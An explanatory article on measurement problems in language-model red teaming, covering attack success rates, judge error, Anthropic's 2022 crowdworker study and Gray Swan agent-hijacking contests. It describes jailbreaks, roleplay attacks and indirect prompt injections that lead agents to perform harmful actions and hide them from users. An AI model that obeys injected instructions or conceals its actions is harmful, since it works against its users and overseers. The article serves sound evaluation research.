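# How far red-team results for language models depend on who does the testing

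## What a red-team result measures and where the tester enters

Red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system on purpose to find behaviour that its developer wants to prevent. Attacks on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually consist of text. In a jailbreak, the attacker gets the model to give help that it would otherwise refuse, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a story or building up to it over a long conversation. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or a file, so that a model working for someone else reads them and acts against its user.

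Developers, government institutes and specialist firms red-team models before release. The tester is the person, team or program that carries out the attacks, and the target is the model or system under attack. Testers include scientists on contract, crowdworkers who earn a few dollars per task, contest entrants, and other language models that write attacks automatically.

Red teams used to produce mainly examples of failures. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, they now often report an attack success rate (ASR) too, and researchers use it to argue that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked. In its simplest form, the ASR is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It depends on both the model and the tester, so a change in either can change it, though it is easy to read as a property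 of the model alone.

### One result, from recruitment to report

In a hypothetical example, a company about to release a chatbot recruits ten people to test it. It gives them an afternoon and a list of twenty things the chatbot must not help with, and counts 12 successes in 100 attempts. It reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 12%.

The company first chose whom to recruit. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes matching testers to the areas under test, which may require expertise in natural science or cybersecurity, knowledge of a region's politics, or a particular language. Ten chemists would recognise the danger in a partial answer about a reaction, where a layperson would dismiss the answer as a failure. Ten hobbyists who swap jailbreaks online might miss that danger, but they would be more likely to get the model to answer at all.

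Testers then need a model, an interface and instructions. OpenAI points out that the model's version matters, because testing an early model without its safeguards does not show whether the safeguards have gaps. An interface that accepts automated requests is more useful to a tester who can program than to one who types each prompt by hand. Pay also affects how testers behave. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which gave entrants who had already succeeded a reason to keep attacking.

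An attempt is one try at making the target misbehave, however many messages it takes. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), a study in which twenty people tried to draw harmful output from a model, attempts averaged 6.7 exchanges and ranged from 1 to 26. How testers divide their messages into attempts affects the denominator of the success rate. A tester who starts afresh after every refusal logs many short failures, while one who keeps arguing in the same conversation logs one long attempt, which may end in success. If the company's ten recruits had all kept arguing, they might have recorded 12 successes in 30 attempts that same afternoon, for a reported rate of 40%.

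The attempt budget is how many tries, or how much time, a tester gets for each goal. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. In the invented case, the judge is a program that reads the 100 conversations and marks 12 as successes.

The last step is to count the successes. If the 12 successes fall on seven of the twenty forbidden goals, the success rate is 12% by attempts but 35% by goals, counting a goal as lost once any attempt on it succeeds. Both rates are in common use under the same name. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5 gives both for a test of prompt injection in coding, in which an automated tester had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the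 40 scenarios. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5, another model in the same table, an added filter lowered the share of successful attempts slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11.

### Four ways in which testers differ

Testers differ in how many attacks they contribute, how often those attacks succeed, which kinds of failure they think to look for, and what they count as success. Each difference affects the attack success rate in its own way, which a single word like "skill" obscures.

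A red-team success rate depends partly on how many attempts each tester makes. Suppose one of the company's ten recruits made 40 of the 100 attempts and succeeded twice, while the other nine made 60 attempts and succeeded ten times. The busy tester's rate is 5% and the rest of the group's is 17%. If the busy tester had made 240 attempts at the same 5% rate, the company would have reported a success rate of 7% (22 of 300) instead of 12%, with no change in the model or in anyone's ability. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) presents a similarly uneven crowdworker dataset, in which about 50 of some 300 people supplied roughly 80% of the attacks.

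Testers who submit many attacks are not necessarily skilled. Nasr and colleagues warn that in open competitions the great majority of attacks may come from inexperienced entrants or from people who submit repeatedly, perhaps with a script. An average over all submissions then understates what a skilled attacker can do to the model, and the model looks safer as more beginners enter.

When people say that red-team results depend on the tester, they usually mean that some testers succeed more often than others. This is clearest when every tester attacks the same target. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), eight language models attacked the same two targets. Against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the attackers' success rates ranged from 2.5% to 10.3%. Against the larger Llama-3.1-70B, they ranged from 1.7% to 13.0%. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, had the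 highest success rate on both targets and outdid attackers many times its size, so a tester's general ability is a poor guide to how well it attacks.

Testers also look for different things. A person who worries about weapons will ask about weapons, and may never think to ask for the text of a copyrighted novel. That choice alone can decide the result. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, which refused between 79% and 93% of them. The models complied fully with copyright requests 46% of the time, the highest rate among the study's twelve categories. A team that focused on copyright and a team that focused on self-harm, where the answers were the most consistent, could report very different figures for the same model.

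The remaining difference is what counts as a success, and unclear cases can change the result substantially. *Dark and Bright Side* classed 52 of its 82 attempts as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. When testers judge their own attempts, a lenient tester will count more of them as successes and so make the model look weaker.

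Handing the decision to a separate judge removes that problem but brings in the judge's own errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If α is the true success rate, then on average

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures the judge wrongly passes) × (1 − α).

Suppose 5% of the company's attempts truly succeeded, and its judge catches 90% of real successes but also passes 8% of failures. The reported success rate would average about 12%, made up of 4.5% real successes and 7.6% misjudged failures, so most of the reported successes would be mistakes. Such errors can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which one attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet with a judge built on ChatGPT.

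It is harder to say how bad automated judges are in general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and other institutions, compared four of them with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. The sample included only responses that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. It left out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the near-chance result applies to the hard cases. More usefully, the paper found that the judges' error depends on the attack. A method that generates thousands of variations and keeps those the judge scores highest will collect the judge's mistakes along with any real successes. Errors from the tester and the judge therefore can't be corrected separately.

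### Why the same attack works only some of the time

The result can change even when the tester, the target and the judge stay the same. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, normally picking each piece at random from a set of candidates, with the likelier ones favoured. A setting called temperature controls how strongly they are favoured. Because of this randomness, the model can refuse an attack on one attempt and answer the same attack, word for word, on another.

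Larsen measured how often this happens by running each of his 876 requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that fixes a sequence of random draws). For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Between 5% and 12% changed even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely candidate. Larsen attributes those changes to small differences in hardware arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge. He tested small models on plain requests without jailbreaks, so the percentages may not apply to the largest systems.

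Because a model's responses vary randomly, the number of attempts affects the measured success rate. If an attack has a chance *p* of working on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that comes to 98%. A tester who repeats a weak attack many times can therefore report a higher success rate than one who tries a stronger attack once. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier paper had reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, after picking the best of 392 responses per request for the first and taking a single final response for the second.

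The formula needs care because *p* is rarely the same for every attack. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes prompt-injection tests in which staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried attacks aimed at five malicious tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% on one try to 80% after 25 tries. If every attack had a 57% chance on each independent try, the rate after 25 tries would have been practically 100%. Some attacks must have worked nearly always and others hardly ever, and repetition helps little with attacks that hardly ever work.

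Measurement science calls the two kinds of stability at issue repeatability and reproducibility. The vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) uses "repeatability" for measurements made over a short period with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, conditions and place. It uses "reproducibility" for measurements made with different operators, places and measuring systems, and adds that a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not. ASTM's guide *E2782-17*, written for industrial gauges, gives the definition of reproducibility closest to red teaming, in which different operators use the same method on identical items. For language models, repeatability means that the same tester gets the same result when repeating the same test under the same conditions, and reproducibility means that different testers get the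 same result when testing the same target.

A red-team test is hard to repeat with human testers. Someone who found a working attack in the first run will remember it in the second, so the second run is not really the same test. A program whose memory the operator can wipe comes much closer to repeating it exactly.

The ordinary margin of error covers only part of this. If each of the company's 100 attempts had an independent 12% chance of success, repeat runs would mostly produce between 6 and 18 successes. That range accounts for luck but not for the effect of using ten other people, which can be large. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, the 95% interval for the least successful attacker on the smaller target runs from 1.8% to 3.4%, and for the most successful from 8.8% to 11.9%. Both intervals are narrow, but neither could be used to predict the other attacker's success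 rate.

### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

None of this matters much if the aim is to find out whether a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". One real success shows that the model can fail in that way, whether it was found by an expert or by an amateur after hundreds of tries. The developer can read the transcript, confirm that the judge was right, and start on a fix.

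A failure to find anything is much weaker evidence, because it depends on who was looking. NIST reports that when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, the strongest attack in a public test suite succeeded 11% of the time. The center's staff then worked with red teamers at the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for the same model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the team had held back.

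Ranking two models by their success rates also requires, roughly, that both rates measure the same quantity and measure it accurately. A workshop paper, *Red Teaming*, concludes that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

Suppose the company from the invented case releases a new version next spring, hires ten new testers, and reports 6 successes in 100 attempts, down from 12. It wants to announce that its chatbot is twice as safe. With only 100 attempts on each side, luck could account for the drop. With 1,000 attempts on each side and the same percentages, luck would be an unlikely explanation, but the drop could still come from the change in testers rather than the change in the model. The new recruits might be less experienced, stricter about what they call a success, or uninterested in the topics where the old version failed.

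Using the same tester for both models ensures that a gap in their results doesn't come from a difference in testers, but it may not settle which model is weaker. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, when Llama-3.1-8B was the attacker, 1.7% of attacks succeeded against the larger target and 2.5% against the smaller one. When Phi-3.5-mini was the attacker, the order reversed, with 13.0% succeeding against the larger target and 10.3% against the smaller. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the reversal could be chance, but a company that had used only one of these attackers could not have noticed it.

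## Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, produced the first large public record of how individual testers differ. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers to attack a set of experimental chatbots. They released the 38,961 attacks in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. A similar public dataset from the previous year had about 5,000 conversations.

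The chatbots are long obsolete, so the success rates of attacks on them are now only of historical interest. The dataset is still useful because every attack has an anonymous ID for the worker who made it, which lets anyone compare the testers as well as the models.

### Twelve targets and two judges

The red team had 324 members, all in the United States. Of these, 307 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 from the freelancing site Upwork. Their job was to make an AI assistant behave badly and say harmful things. The researchers suggested some topics and discouraged obvious profanity, but otherwise left the method to the workers. Before each attack, workers briefly described their plan, and afterwards they rated the attack's success from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). MTurk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per task of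 five conversations, and Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

Most conversations lasted one to four exchanges. At each turn, the interface showed two possible replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful reply, compared with one for an ordinary user.

The study had twelve target models, one for each combination of three sizes and four types. The sizes were 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The "plain" type was a general language model given one sample conversation so that it would chat. The "prompted" type was given fourteen sample conversations of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The "rejection sampling" type wrote sixteen replies and displayed only the two that a separate scoring program rated least harmful. The researchers trained the last type with reinforcement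 learning from human feedback (RLHF), in this case to write replies that the same scoring program rated highly.

The researchers also used that scoring program, which the study calls a harmlessness preference model, as a second measure alongside the workers' own ratings. It scored each of the assistant's replies, with lower scores for more harmful text, and the researchers kept the lowest score in each conversation. The program was trained on the workers' choices between paired replies, and the researchers had deliberately not defined "harmful" for them, so neither measure was independent of the testers.

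The study's best-known result, that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, appears in the harmlessness scores but not in the workers' ratings. The scores showed no trend with size for the other three model types, and the ratings showed no clear trend for any type. The score is the less neutral measure here because RLHF training had pushed those models to raise it, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Both measures showed that rejection sampling made a model hard to attack and that the fourteen sample conversations made little difference.

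The researchers assigned workers to targets at random and did not tell them which one they had. For workers who made many attacks, this comes close to a crossed design, in which the same testers attack every model. However, the 52-billion-parameter prompted model received 17,739 attacks, or 46% of the total, because the researchers needed them to train the scoring program. Each of the other targets received between 1,151 and 3,081.

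The rejection-sampling and RLHF models depended on the scoring program, which depended on earlier attacks. Those two types must therefore have been added to the study late, and workers who left early could not have attacked them. If the workforce changed over those eight months, the effect of that change could look partly like a difference between models, despite the random assignment.

### Prolific workers and effective workers

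About fifty workers supplied roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging around 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. This is partly because MTurk workers were paid by the task, so those who finished tasks faster earned more per hour.

Some workers saved time by writing a template that requested an insult and submitting it repeatedly with different words filled in. Ganguli and colleagues describe these attacks as low in quality and warn users of the dataset that many are redundant, so a worker's high attack count is not evidence of skill.

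Templates also make a success rate look more certain than it is. If one version of a request fails, the next will probably fail for the same reason. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, *n* results with a correlation of *r* between them carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 attacks carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

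The study estimated each worker's effectiveness separately from their volume of work, using the harmlessness scores of the replies they obtained, and gave each estimate a 95% confidence interval. Some workers were particularly effective.

An estimate of a worker's effectiveness is more precise when the worker made more attacks. If each attack is scored as a success or failure and about 35% succeed, 620 independent attacks would give a worker's success rate to within about 4 percentage points. With 28 attacks, the margin would be about 18 points, which is too wide to tell a good attacker from a lucky one. The estimates for most of the 324 workers were this imprecise. The published charts sort workers by number of attacks in one panel and by effectiveness in another, so they do not show whether the workers who made the most attacks were more or less effective than the rest.

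A worker's estimate also depends on the choice of subject. Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, used a clustering program to sort the public attacks by type of harm. By their counts, attacks succeeded 28% of the time for malicious uses, such as making drugs, 21% for discriminatory or hateful content, and 18% for private or sensitive information. These rates are rough because the mix of models attacked differed slightly across the three categories.

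### The mixed-effects model, term by term

Differences between workers could distort a comparison between models if, for example, the better attackers happened to face one model more often. In an appendix, Ganguli and colleagues check for this with a linear mixed-effects model, a statistical method that splits each result into contributions from several sources. In words, their equation is:

result = baseline + worker + *a* × intent + *b* × platform + size + intervention + (size × intervention) + chance

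The result is either the worker's rating or the lowest harmlessness score in the conversation. The researchers fitted the equation to each.

The worker term is a random intercept, one number per person that shifts all of that person's results by the same amount. The spread of these numbers measures tester variance, the variation in results that comes from differences between testers when the target is the same.

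Intent is the score that the harmlessness program gave to the worker's written plan. It is included as a control because some workers may try to get more harmful replies than others. The control is crude because the program was trained on assistants' replies, not people's plans, and a single harmfulness score cannot distinguish between topics.

The Platform variable is 1 for MTurk workers and 0 for Upwork workers. The researchers had no particular reason to expect a difference between the two groups, and with only 17 Upwork workers they could not have measured a small one.

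The size and intervention terms represent the study's main comparison, between models of different sizes and types ("interventions"). The last pair, size × intervention, lets the effect of an intervention depend on model size. This pair is necessary to represent the finding that RLHF models improve with scale while other types do not. Together with the baseline, these terms give each of the twelve targets its own average.

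An invented example shows what the intercept does. A skilled worker succeeds in 60% of attempts against model A and 50% against model B, while a beginner succeeds in 20% and 10%. Both do 10 percentage points better against A, so A is the weaker model. By chance, the skilled worker makes 20 attempts on A and 80 on B, and the beginner makes 80 on A and 20 on B.

| | Attempts on A | Successes | Attempts on B | Successes |
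|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | 20 | 12 | 80 | 40 |
| Beginner | 80 | 16 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 28 | 100 | 42 |

The raw averages are 28% for A and 42% for B, which reverses the true ranking. The skilled worker's results are 20 points above the midpoint between the two workers, and the beginner's are 20 points below it. After subtracting these intercepts, both workers' results are 40% for A and 30% for B, which is the correct order.

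A random intercept also models workers' abilities as a bell curve and pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly for workers who made fewer attacks. A beginner who succeeds on the first three tries is therefore not rated the best attacker in the study. In the simplest case, the estimate for a worker with *n* attacks keeps a share *n* / (*n* + *k*) of the worker's raw difference from the average, where *k* is the variance within one worker's results divided by the variance between workers. If *k* were 10, the estimate would keep half of the difference for someone with 10 attacks and 98% for someone with 620.

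With these controls in place, Ganguli and colleagues found that their main comparisons between models still held.

### How far the control reaches

That finding is believable, largely because workers were assigned to models at random. This should spread strong and weak attackers fairly evenly across the models, so correcting for worker ability should not change much. The check is good reason to think that the differences between models did not come merely from a few strong or busy workers being assigned to particular models.

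It does nothing, however, to make the overall success rate, about 35% by the workers' own ratings, hold for a different group of testers.

The appendix gives no coefficients from before and after the correction, and no figure for the variance between workers. It therefore shows that workers differed, but not how large that difference was compared with the difference between models. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the variance for each random intercept in a simulated exercise, in which one program attacked five models under varying instructions, including a version of Anthropic's from 2022. A typical shift from one target model to another multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.31, and a typical shift from one type of harm to another multiplied them by 1.24, so the type of harm mattered nearly as much as the model.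 The analysis has no equivalent figure for testers because the same program made all the attacks.

The more serious limit is that the intercept gives each worker a single number, as if a good attacker were better by the same amount against every target. Ganguli and colleagues give a reason to doubt this when they write that workers "attacked different model types and sizes in different ways". If some testers do better against one model and others do better against another, there is a tester-by-model interaction, which an intercept cannot represent.

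Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of problem across languages in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, which put 363 attack scenarios to four models in English and Mexican Spanish. With text-only prompts in English, attacks succeeded 55.4% of the time against Pixtral Large and 30.5% against Qwen Omni. In Spanish the rates were 33.3% and 36.4%, making Qwen Omni the more vulnerable of the two. Subtracting a fixed amount from every English score could not produce this reversal. The two conditions differed in the prompts' language and the panel of judges but used the same attackers, so the study is an analogy rather than direct evidence about crowdworkers.

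If the 2022 workers did differ in this way, the busiest of them would have determined the result. For example, suppose the fifty prolific workers all do 10 points better against model A, everyone else does 10 points better against model B, and each person divides their attempts evenly between the models. The fitted gap is an average weighted by number of attempts, so it equals 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. The analysis would rank A as the weaker model, although about five workers in six had found the opposite. The intercept therefore corrects for a busy worker's general ability but still gives heavy weight to that worker's particular strengths and weaknesses.

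The usual remedy is a random slope, which gives each worker a separate estimate of the gap between models. The variance of those slopes would measure the interaction between worker and model. Anyone could try this on the public data, which contain the worker's ID, the platform, the model's size and type, the worker's rating and both harmlessness scores. The IDs run from 0 to 318, which allows for only 319 workers rather than 324, but this small mismatch would hardly affect the result.

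The data could probably support such an estimate for the busiest workers but for few others. Without the one heavily attacked model, there are 21,222 attacks on eleven targets. If the prolific workers also made 80% of these and spread them evenly across the targets, they averaged about 31 attacks each per target. The remaining workers would average between one and two, which is far too few for an estimate.

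Published estimates of either the between-worker variance or the interaction are hard to find. Harandizadeh and colleagues used the same public files but grouped the attacks by harm and did not analyse the workers. In a related study, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 experienced red teamers wrote 726 prompts, and the researchers sent every prompt to all four models, so no model faced a stronger group of attackers than another. But the study included random intercepts only for prompts and for the people who judged the replies, not for the 26 writers, so it does not show how much the attackers differed either. Its prompts were also single messages written in advance, whereas the 2022 workers could adapt after each reply, which is one of the likelier sources of a tester-by-model interaction.

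### How far people agreed on success

Ganguli and colleagues checked how much the workers' ratings of their own attacks depended on the rater. They took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, and had three reviewers rate each conversation on the same scale from 0 to 4.

They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic for several people sorting the same items into categories. Some agreement arises by luck, and kappa removes it:

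kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Among the original worker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes (3 or 4) or no (0, 1 or 2), and to at most 0.55 when they also left out the original worker.

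If 35% of the verdicts were yes, two people voting at random would agree 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.49 then means that two people who read the same conversation agreed on whether the attack had worked about 77% of the time, and 0.55 means about 80%. Ganguli and colleagues call the agreement "poor to fair". By a common rule of thumb, which Harandizadeh and colleagues cite, values above 0.6 are substantial and those below 0.2 are slight at best. All three kappas fall in between.

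The figure of 0.32 probably overstates the disagreement. Fleiss's kappa treats ratings as unordered categories, so a 3 and a 4 count as disagreeing just as much as a 0 and a 4. Kappa and similar statistics can also fall sharply when nearly all the verdicts are the same, because chance agreement is then already high. In the bilingual study, where most replies were harmless, Ford and colleagues obtained 0.53 on one chance-corrected measure and 0.97 on another designed to resist that effect. The effect should have been milder in the 2022 study, where success rates were near a third, but it is still a reason not to rank studies by their kappas when their success rates differ widely.

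Much of the disagreement may have come from how much the question left to personal judgment. Reviewers had to decide how far the worker had got the assistant to "say something bad". *JailMeter* (2026) asked three annotators a narrower question, whether a response fully answered the original malicious request, and reported high agreement on a sample of 100.

The success rate also depends on which ratings count as success. Harandizadeh and colleagues counted only the top rating of 4. By that standard, 8,934 of the 38,961 attacks (23%) succeeded, compared with the 35% reported in the original study from the same ratings.

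Because of this disagreement, a worker's intercept reflects both skill and generosity when the result is the worker's own rating. This has little effect on comparisons between models if a generous worker is equally generous to all of them, but it matters more if generosity depends on the style of the reply. The rejection-sampling models often avoided harm by being evasive, and one worker might give an evasive answer a 0 where another would see a partial success. Kappa is slightly higher without the original workers, which suggests that attackers and onlookers judge somewhat differently, though it does not show which group is stricter.

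### Attacks missing from the data

Anthropic's staff also attacked the models informally and found methods that do not appear in the released data. The main one was the roleplay attack, in which the tester asks the model to play a malevolent character. It worked on the RLHF model by exploiting its training to be helpful.

No statistical control could have corrected for this, because the mixed-effects model can only reweight attacks that somebody made. Adding roleplay attacks might also have affected the twelve targets differently. The staff described the weakness in the RLHF model, which had tied with rejection sampling on the harmlessness score at the largest size. The two might not have tied if a few prolific workers had known about roleplay attacks.

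The workers also never asked for a malicious program, although the models had trained partly on Python code. Ganguli and colleagues thought that more expert testers might have tried. They also thought they could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity. Some workers asked for help with explosives or illegal drugs, but the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers.

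The 2022 attacks have since become a fixed test. According to *Anthropic Red Team*, a page from AIMS, a research group at Stanford, the university's HELM Safety leaderboard has tested 81 models on 995 items from the dataset, using an automated judge. The page reports that the test is now saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes much between the models. Reusing the same prompts keeps differences between testers from affecting the comparison, but it also limits the test to attacks that a few hundred crowdworkers had thought to try by mid-2022.

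## The Gray Swan competitions of 2025 and 2026

Any fixed set of attacks goes out of date, and one remedy is to pay people to keep inventing new ones. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has done this since September 2024 through the Arena, a public website where anyone can compete for money by trying to make AI models break their rules. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which collects the company's test results, lists 19 such contests and more than $1 million in prizes. Two of the contests, one from spring 2025 and one whose results came out in March 2026, are documented well enough to show how much a public ranking of models depends on who takes part.

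### How the two contests worked

The targets were agents, which are models that use software tools to do things like read email, edit a calendar or run commands on a computer. Each scenario gave an agent a job and a set of rules, and gave participants one specific thing to make it do. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and participants tried to get it to reveal another patient's records.

The first contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with new scenarios every week. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and that over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants wrote to the agent directly in some scenarios and used indirect prompt injection in others, planting text in data the agent would read.

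The second contest used only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen.

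Participants did not know whose model they were attacking. In 2025 the organisers named the models after stars and constellations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning was "Polaris", and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was "Capella". This kept a company's reputation from attracting or deterring attackers, but participants could still learn after a few tries that Capella was easy and Polaris was hard, and they were free to choose their targets accordingly.

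In 2025, 161 people shared $171,800 in prizes. Some prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, which Gray Swan calls "breaks", and others rewarded speed or being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario. Under Gray Swan's posted rules, the first 50 newcomers to achieve a break would also each receive $100, and participants had to keep their breaks private until 30 days after the contest ended. The 2026 contest had $40,000 in prizes.

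Automated judges made most of the decisions. In 2025, programs checked whether the agent had used a forbidden tool, and three language models voted when the content of a reply mattered. A participant whose attack failed could appeal, first to a stronger model and then to staff at the UK AI Security Institute. Participants had no reason to appeal a success, so appeals could correct only attacks wrongly judged as failures. Zou and colleagues found by hand some failed attacks that had been judged successful. In one case, the goal was to make an agent write French against its instructions, and a participant satisfied the judge by having the agent repeat a single French word that resembles an English one. In 2026, a program checked the action, and a language model then decided whether the agent's reply had concealed it.

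Both contests ranked models by successes divided by chats, so each chat counts as one attempt. According to Gray Swan (2025), success rates in the first contest ranged from 1.47% for Polaris to 6.49% for Capella. In the second, they ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How few people did most of the attacking

In the 2026 contest, the top 50 users accounted for about 88% of activity. They made nearly 4,800 attempts each on average, while the other 414 made about 80 each. As in the 2022 crowdworker data, the average attempt is therefore a poor guide to the average participant.

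The top 50 users account for 88% of successes as well as 88% of attempts. If the same 50 people lead both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, and had more successes because they tried more times. But the figure doesn't show whether the organisers ranked users separately on each count. If they did, some of the busiest attackers may have had little success, and some of the top scorers may have made far fewer attempts.

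Individual participants also influenced the results through the methods they found. After the contest, the organisers searched a selection of the successful attacks for near-identical texts that had worked in at least three scenarios, and found five clusters. The broadest cluster contained 63 attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each supplied one of the next three clusters. The fifth, which covered three scenarios, came from nine people. The organisers had capped the selection at nine attacks per model and scenario, so these counts probably understate how often each person used the method.

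The discovery of a widely reusable attack can change a model's record partway through a contest. The number of successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, two Chinese open-weight models, rose sharply around the time participants discovered such attacks. Both models might have finished with lower attack success rates if one or two of those participants had not entered.

For 2025 there is no comparable figure for the share of attempts, but the leaderboard allows a rough estimate of the share of successes. It ranked people by "unique breaks", and the ten highest scores Gray Swan lists add up to 8,955. The contest had 62,137 successes in all, so these ten people, about 0.5% of the participants, supplied at least 14% of them. Their share could be higher, because repeat successes on the same model and scenario presumably did not count as unique.

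The top five all scored exactly 924, and speed decided their order. That number is 44 × 21, the number of scenarios times one fewer than the number of models, so these five had probably beaten every combination open to them. If so, the scoring drew the most ambitious participants towards every model, which helps in comparing models, but their successes can't be used to tell which model was weaker, because each participant had about the same number against each one. Only the number of attempts they needed could show that, and the leaderboard doesn't include it.

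### Why the organisers trust the ranking

The organisers of the 2026 contest recognised that letting attackers choose their targets could distort the results, but they gave four reasons to think the ranking still reflected the models. Most models had a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. Models with more attackers did not have clearly higher or lower success rates. The ranking stayed largely the same as the contest went on, and successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. The main trends also held when the organisers replayed successful attacks against every model.

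The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the method of analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the models "differed sharply" and suggests that such contests can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. The organisers, however, warned against reading the absolute rates as measures of a model's security in real use, because effort was uneven.

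The first two reasons concern the number of people who attacked each model. The head counts make it unlikely that Gemini 2.5 Pro looked weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 because more people attacked it. But each model faced only 130 to 160 of the 464 participants, about a third, so two models could have faced the same number of people but largely different ones.

The stable order is good evidence that the differences between models are not due to luck. Every model except GPT-5.1, which joined late, received at least 9,000 attempts, and chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of several percentage points over that many. The stable order is much weaker evidence that the choice of testers had no effect. If skilled participants favour one target in the first week and keep favouring it, the gap they create will still be there in the third week.

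### Equal head counts with unequal effort

A ranking can pass those first three checks and still be wrong. In an invented example, models A and B are equally robust. An expert succeeds in 20% of attempts against either, and a group of novices succeeds in 1%. Everyone attacks both models, but the expert attacks A more often.

| | Attempts on A | Successes | Attempts on B | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
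| Expert | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Novices | 4,000 | 40 | 4,000 | 40 |
| Total | 5,000 | 240 | 4,200 | 80 |

The success rate is 4.8% for A and 1.9% for B, so A appears two and a half times as vulnerable, although no participant found any difference between the two. The same number of people tested each model. If the expert spreads the work evenly over the contest, A will also lead throughout. Separate rates for the expert and the novices would reveal the mistake, as would a crossed design in which each person makes a fixed number of attempts on each model.

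When testers give up can have a similar effect. Suppose one expert and one novice, with the same abilities as before, attack a single model, and each stops after one success. On average the expert needs five attempts and the novice needs 100, so across many such pairs about 1.9% of attempts would succeed. If the novices instead give up after 20 failures, most of them never succeed, but they also add far fewer failures to the total, so the success rate rises to about 5.1% and the model appears more vulnerable.

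Something like this may have happened in 2025, because the more robust models tended to receive more attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning received 118,905 attempts, and Llama 3.1 405B received 57,382. Participants who had beaten a model in a given scenario had less reason to continue, while those who had not could keep trying. The extra attempts on the Claude model therefore probably included many by people who were struggling, though the totals don't show how skilled they were.

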